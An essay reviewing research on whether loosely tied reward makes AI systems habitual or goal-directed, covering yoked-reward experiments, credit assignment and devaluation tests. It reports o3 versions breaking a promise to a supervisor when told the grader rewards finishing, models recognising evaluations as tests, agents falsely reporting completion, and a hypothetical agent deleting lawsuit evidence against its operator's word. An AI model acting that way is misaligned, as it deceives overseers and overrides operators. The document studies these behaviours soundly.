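Mao and colleagues kept the answers and rewards the same and varied the learner. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, started with identical learners and varied whether the rewards depended on their answers. The design comes from a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its yoked partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Using copies of a language model removes the initial differences that always exist between two dogs.

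In Schulz's first experiment, copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which they chose A or B twice. The contingent copy in each pair had a 90% chance of a reward after choosing B and then A, and a 10% chance after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Either copy also lost 0.2 points whenever it chose B first, a penalty representing the effort of pressing the panel. Training had 64 updates with eight plays each, and every update also included practice on a second game, which was the same for all copies.

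The contingent copies chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies in 634. Schulz then kept only the copies' weights and trained them on a new version of the game, with different symbols and each of the four possible sequences as the target in turn. Schulz measured learning as a copy's average performance during this training minus its performance at the start. The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins, and the contingent copy gained more in all eight pairs. Both groups ended at about the same level, so control affected how fast they learned rather than how well.

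A head start can't explain the whole result. When the new target was AA or BB, the contingent copies began slightly behind their twins but were about 10 to 12 points ahead after four updates. The overall advantage also appeared in all eight repetitions from separately trained starting models (3.02 points on average) and in all four with the larger Qwen3-1.7B (3.90 points). But the advantage was small and uncertain when the target was A and then B, which every copy had been practising in the second game.

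Schulz added reference copies, which practised the second game but learned nothing from rewards, to find out whether control had helped the contingent copies or its absence had harmed the yoked ones. Contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Yoked copies gained only 0.56 points more than the reference copies, which could be due to chance. The effect therefore came mostly from the benefit of control. Among the dogs, by contrast, the yoked ones did worse than those that had never received shocks.

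The contingent copies had also practised different answers. When Schulz trained more copies to imitate those answers without rewards, they gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, nearly as much as the contingent copies had. So most of the benefit could have come from practising one sequence consistently.

The second experiment removed this difference by using only answers written in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, and two of the eight plays in each update earned a reward. The rewards always went to the two plays with B and then A for the contingent copy, and to two plays picked at random for its twin. The copies then learned a new task, with three options and three choices in a row, from correct examples instead of rewards. The contingent copies gained 8.67 points more than their twins and were ahead in all 16 pairs.

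The same answers affected the models differently. As in the earlier example with eight answers, the contingent copy's updates kept moving it in one direction, while its twin's mostly cancelled out. Schulz leaves open whether faster learning requires rewards that follow the answers or only updates in a consistent direction, and the copies that learned by imitation make the second possibility plausible. The second experiment also had no reference copies, so it can't show how much of the 8.67 points was a gain from control and how much was harm from random rewards.

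Schulz also built a simplified mathematical model of each copy from its weights and used it to forecast the first experiment's results quite accurately before the new training began. The predicted advantage almost disappeared when both twins had the same sensitivity to training but kept their own starting answers. Control seems to have changed how strongly each update affected a twin, which couldn't be detected from the twin's answers alone.

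Schulz suggests that noisy graders could have a milder version of the same effect, so that models trained on less reliable rewards learn more slowly later. One could test this by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of questions in a real training run. So far the evidence comes from small models playing simple games, using a rule they had learned before the rewards began. Schulz ran no devaluation test, so the experiments measure how fast the copies learned something new, but not whether their answers were goal-directed or habitual. The yoked copies' situation was also closer to contingency degradation than to an interval schedule, in which every reward still depends on a response.

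### Credit over long agent tasks

Late reward is a growing problem because language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps to finish a task. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual set-up. At each turn the agent reasons, takes an action such as searching a database, and sees the result. After its final answer, it receives a single reward of 1 or 0. *GraphHCA* (2026) defines credit assignment as working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome.

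Standard GRPO doesn't do this, because it gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If the agent makes a foolish search on turn 3 but recovers and succeeds, training makes that search more likely along with everything else the agent did. Such errors tend to average out over many episodes, but more slowly when tasks are long. Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. Suppose an agent makes each decision correctly 90% of the time and must get every decision right. It completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, so a group of eight attempts usually includes both successes and failures. It completes a fifty-step task only 0.5% of the time, so about 96% of groups consist entirely of failures, and the model learns nothing from them because their rewards are all equal.

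Scoring each step separately is an obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. A second model that estimates the value of each situation takes a lot of computation to train when it is as large as a language model. Comparing individual steps across attempts assigns credit more precisely, but the estimates are noisier because few attempts pass through the same situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for each step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was at that step.

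Another approach assigns credit in hindsight. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model review each of its own episodes once the outcome was known and re-estimate the value of each step. Compared with GRPO, this raised success rates by 7.7% on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, and by 13.8% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. *GraphHCA* avoids the extra review by dividing the chance of success after each step by the chance before it. If an action raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the action deserves credit, even if the attempt later fails.

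The tasks in this research are still short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have tested their methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while agents that fix real software often take 50 to 100 turns or more. At that length, even estimating credit for each turn takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable. Most methods also assume a dependable final score. When the score comes from a learned rater that is itself uncertain, the reward is both late and noisy, and the survey describes credit assignment under those conditions as largely unsolved.

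## Whether loosely tied reward makes an AI habit-like

The animal experiments suggest an argument about AI:

1. When reward depends only weakly on what animals do, they tend to form habits.
2. In much AI training, reward depends only weakly on what the system does.
3. Machines resemble animals in this respect.
4. Such training therefore produces systems that act out of habit, not systems that pursue goals.

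Many worries about advanced AI concern a system that skilfully pursues a goal its developers never intended. If the argument is sound, systems trained with reward only loosely tied to their actions should pose less of this danger, because they would repeat behaviour strengthened in training rather than aim at a result.

The claim about animals has important exceptions, since some of Garr's rats became goal-directed on interval schedules. The claim about AI training covers several kinds of loosely tied reward. Only reward that levels off as effort increases resembles an interval schedule. A random grader is closer to contingency degradation, and a late score is closer to delayed food. But the argument depends most on the claim that machines respond to loosely tied reward as animals do, which is false for many machine-learning systems.

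### Learners with only one system

Most explanations of the schedule effect assume that an animal has two systems and that the schedule affects how much each contributes. A purely model-free learner has only one system. Like Niv's learner, it might press more slowly on an interval schedule than on a ratio schedule, but by the devaluation test it would be habitual on both from the start, because an unannounced devaluation would not change its pressing without further training.

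Devaluing the outcome might not change a policy-gradient learner at all. If it repeatedly receives the outcome with a score of 0, it learns nothing, because the scores never differ. To acquire something like a rat's aversion, it would have to choose between the outcome and something better until it learned to refuse the outcome. Even then, learning to refuse it would affect pressing only if the network happened to connect the two.

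A model-free learner could become sensitive to an outcome's value if that value changed during training. Suppose each press carries a small penalty, and a display shows whether pellets are worth 1 or 0. If the display changes often during training, pressing only when it shows 1 earns the most reward, so training favours that policy on both ratio and interval schedules. The agent would then stop pressing as soon as pellets became worthless. This sensitivity would come from variation in the pellets' value, not from how closely reward was tied to pressing.

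Tests on simulated agents don't always separate these possibilities. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent that first chose between a lever, which gave a reward of 1 half the time, and leisure, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards, and leisure gave an extra 1 half the time. The researchers measured lever pressing after 750 more trials with these rewards, so the agent could adjust by trial and error. The test therefore measures how quickly the agent unlearns. In a variant called contingency degradation, leisure kept giving 0.1 and the lever gave nothing. This is closer to extinction than to the rat procedure, which adds free food while pressing still earns food.

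### What a language model already knows

A language model is a better candidate for having both habitual and goal-directed control. Before any reward training, it has learned from a vast amount of text, including text about prices, games and people who stop working when the pay stops. If someone tells it that an outcome is now worthless, it may infer, without experiencing the change, that the action producing that outcome is pointless. Its answer can therefore reflect both the tendencies that reward training has strengthened and what it infers from the prompt.

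Looser reward might make such a model less habitual, however. Consistent rewards push a model steadily towards one answer, while the effects of random rewards mostly cancel out. Closely tied reward should therefore build a stronger tendency. A model trained with looser reward would stay nearer to its original behaviour, and might stop more readily when told to expect no reward. This prediction is the reverse of the schedule effect in rats. It is based only on how the updates work, but it is at least as plausible as the analogy with animals.

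One recent result suggests a likeness between language models and rats. In Edward Tolman's experiments, rats explored a maze without food, and their performance once there was food suggested that they had already learned the layout. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models trained first without rewards and then with them did slightly better at mathematics and at operating graphical interfaces than models rewarded throughout. However, one larger model got worse on some tests under both kinds of training. Exploration without reward may improve a model by bringing out a skill it already has, as random rewards can, so the gains needn't mean that the models had learned anything like a map.

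### A devaluation experiment for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment that could test such claims directly. They are interested in compulsive behaviour. Claire Gillan and co-workers found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. They also responded more often than healthy people for outcomes they had been told were worthless. This could reflect weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits.

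In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenters then devalue an outcome in one of two ways. They can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or they can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent then responds without feedback, as a rat does in an extinction test. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from the two explanations:

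| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against long training | Ignores devaluation after both | Ignores it only after long training |
| Asking which response earns which outcome | Poor knowledge | Good knowledge |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | Still ignores devaluation | Responds to devaluation again |

Unlike a rat, a language model has read about habits, so it might keep responding after long training because texts describe people doing so. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", the same model without the training but with a written account of it. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the description alone is enough to produce the result. If it stops, the training probably made the difference, provided that the told copy can use such a description on some other task. Even then, reading about training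 may not affect a model the way training does.

Schulz and Scheuber also propose asking models from other developers to predict the behavioural results in advance. Those models might well predict the excess-habit pattern because textbooks describe habits that way, and a result that can be predicted from textbooks is little evidence of what happened inside the agent. They therefore rely most on silencing the pathway from cue to response, which changes the network but not the text it reads. But this requires separate components for habit and goal-directed control, and researchers can rarely divide current networks so cleanly.

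Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment, and nobody else seems to have published one like it. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none included a told copy.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment that sounds similar but tests something else. A model would move through a maze containing gold and mould. After each move, instead of giving a written reward, experimenters would shift the model's internal activity along an axis thought to represent how well things are going. If they later swapped the signals that follow gold and mould, the model should learn to seek mould. A model-free learner could also pass this test, because it would receive the new signals after its own moves.

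### What would count as a habit

The proposed experiment varies the length of training, so testing the argument about loose reward would require more copies of the AI. One could train on a ratio schedule, another on an interval schedule and a third with some rewards given regardless of its actions. Yoking would equalise the number of rewards. Each copy would also receive a second outcome free, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. The experimenter could then duplicate each copy, devaluing the earned outcome for one duplicate and the free outcome for another. Unlike two groups of rats, the duplicates would be identical until the devaluation.

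The strongest evidence of habit would be an agent that kept responding as much for a worthless outcome as for a valued one, even though it could correctly say what the response earned and that the outcome was now worthless. A briefly trained copy and a told copy should both stop responding. If the argument about loose reward is right, the habit should also appear sooner or more strongly in the loosely rewarded copies.

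Other factors could mimic or hide a habit. A model might keep responding because the prompt told it to play the game, so the instructions should leave it free to stop. Pressing also has no downside for a machine unless the experimenter adds one, so an agent that expects neither gain nor loss has no reason to stop. Deducting a little reward for each response, or offering a more rewarding alternative, would give it one. Experimenters should also test the agent both with and without written reasoning, because a model that reasons first might override a strong tendency, like the people in Hardwick's experiment who had time to prepare.

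### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The nearest existing test changes a model's beliefs about which action earns reward, but not the value of the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse.

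Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 points earlier.

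The late version's choice changed with what it believed the action would earn, roughly as the belief criterion for goal-directed action requires. If reward had merely strengthened a tendency to finish tasks, the documents should have made little difference. More training increased this sensitivity, whereas the classic effect of practice in rats is to reduce it. In milder tests of coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also gained influence during training. The relative influence of users and developers changed much less.

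However, the experiment didn't compare closely tied with loosely tied reward. It also didn't test the desire criterion, which would require making the grader's approval worthless. The same method could do this by training one copy on documents stating that nobody uses the scores any more. That may work better than an announcement in the prompt, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such an announcement as a test and answer accordingly.

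### Planning without a built-in model

Model-free training can also produce networks that plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around walls onto targets. It can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and co-workers introduced a network for such games that repeats its internal computation several times before each move. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, yet it played better when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

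Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which squares the agent would later step onto and where it would push each box. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate. The network seemed to build routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to drop any that turned out to be blocked.

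To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers altered them. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the network's activity to represent the short route as one the agent would not take. Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Changes in random directions did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time as these representations became clearer.

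Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's internal channels represent a route, each for movement in one direction, and learned connections extend the route one square at a time. These connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Erasing what the route channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels.

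So "model-free" describes how researchers trained the network, not everything it learned. This weakens the simple argument that a model-free learner must be habitual. But nobody changed the value of getting boxes onto targets. The agent could be an excellent planner and still push boxes onto worthless targets, because its training never gave it a reason to check their value. A fairer test would use two kinds of target and teach the agent, outside the puzzle, that one kind no longer earned reward. Reward in Sokoban also depends closely on the agent's moves, so these results don't show whether a looser link between moves and reward would produce less planning.

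### The agent that ran past the coin

Earlier work on goal misgeneralisation found that close contingency doesn't guarantee the intended goal either. A system misgeneralises its goal when it stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example from 2022, in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both policies earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

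People usually describe this agent as having the wrong goal, but it could equally have had a habit of running right. Researchers could help separate these explanations by testing it on a level where a wall blocks the direct route and the only way to the right-hand end starts by going left. An agent that took the detour would be aiming for the end of the level, while one that kept running into the wall would be repeating a practised movement. Either way, it would ignore the coin, even though collecting the coin was the only source of reward in training.

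### How steadily language-model agents pursue goals

Researchers have measured goal-directedness in language models in several ways, none of them equivalent to the devaluation test. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as how far a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

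Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each ability separately. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. These models measured blocks carefully when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was one step in building a tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The researchers acknowledge that counting measurements can't distinguish deliberate from habitual behaviour, because a language model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same output and could seem highly persistent for that reason alone.

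*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that looks more like habit. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. The agent always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the tendency probably came from pretraining, not from loosely tied reward.

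The same agent nearly always reached the goal in the grids with the useless key, and rotating or reflecting ordinary grids did not detectably change its performance. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of each grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be coincidence, but others suggest the agent was heading for its goal using an inaccurate map.

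Agents can easily stop early on longer tasks. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when 100 were required. In the devaluation test, a habit shows up as carrying on for too long, so stopping too soon isn't a habit in that sense. The agent may have lost count or accepted its own false report that the work was complete.

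Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. In all the tasks Hägele and colleagues studied, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. They therefore expect some future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

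These results are evidence against the view that an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal, but they don't show that AI is habitual. A strong habit produces the same response every time, so when the response is wrong, the error is mostly bias. Steadily pursuing a wrong goal also produces mostly bias. Measuring consistency therefore can't distinguish a habit from a wrong goal, but changing the value of the outcome and checking whether the behavior changes can.

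Researchers also disagree about whether language models have stable preferences, which an agent needs for its actions to depend on an outcome's value. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied statements by degrees and found models less consistent than earlier work had suggested. A model might prefer A to B and an improved version of A to the original, yet prefer B to the improved version. Reasoning seemed to matter more for consistency than size did. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that consistency improves with size and that developers increasingly train for it because long tasks require steady reactions to setbacks, but acknowledges that models' personas still drift over long sessions.

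*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared language models' results on standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a statistical model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Besides preferences, the statistical model includes a tendency to repeat the previous action regardless of its expected outcome. This tendency resembles habits in Miller's model, which grow through repetition alone. Estimating it after training with closely tied and with loosely tied reward would be an easy first check on whether loosely tied reward increases it.

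### Which systems the argument would cover

Even if machines responded to schedules as rats do, the argument wouldn't apply to training on problems with checkable answers, which has done most to improve language models at mathematics and coding. Such training resembles a ratio schedule, so by the same analogy it should favour goal pursuit. The growing sensitivity of o3 to its grader is consistent with this, although the researchers had no loosely rewarded version for comparison.

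When reward really is only loosely tied to a model's actions, the simplest prediction is that the model learns less from it. Schulz's yoked copies later learned about as fast as copies without reward training, which fits weak learning better than it fits habit. A model that has learned little from its rewards will mostly behave as it did after pretraining, and it may already pursue goals that people describe to it. Loosely tied reward is therefore not a dependable way to keep a system from pursuing goals.

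Habits would also bring their own dangers. A habit may sensibly save effort while circumstances stay the same, but it continues after its purpose has gone. Suppose long training has taught a software agent to delete old files whenever a disk fills up. Its operator then says the files are evidence in a lawsuit and free space no longer matters. A goal-directed agent whose only goal was free space would now have no reason to delete anything. A habitual agent might understand the message and repeat it correctly when asked, but still delete the files the next time the disk filled up.
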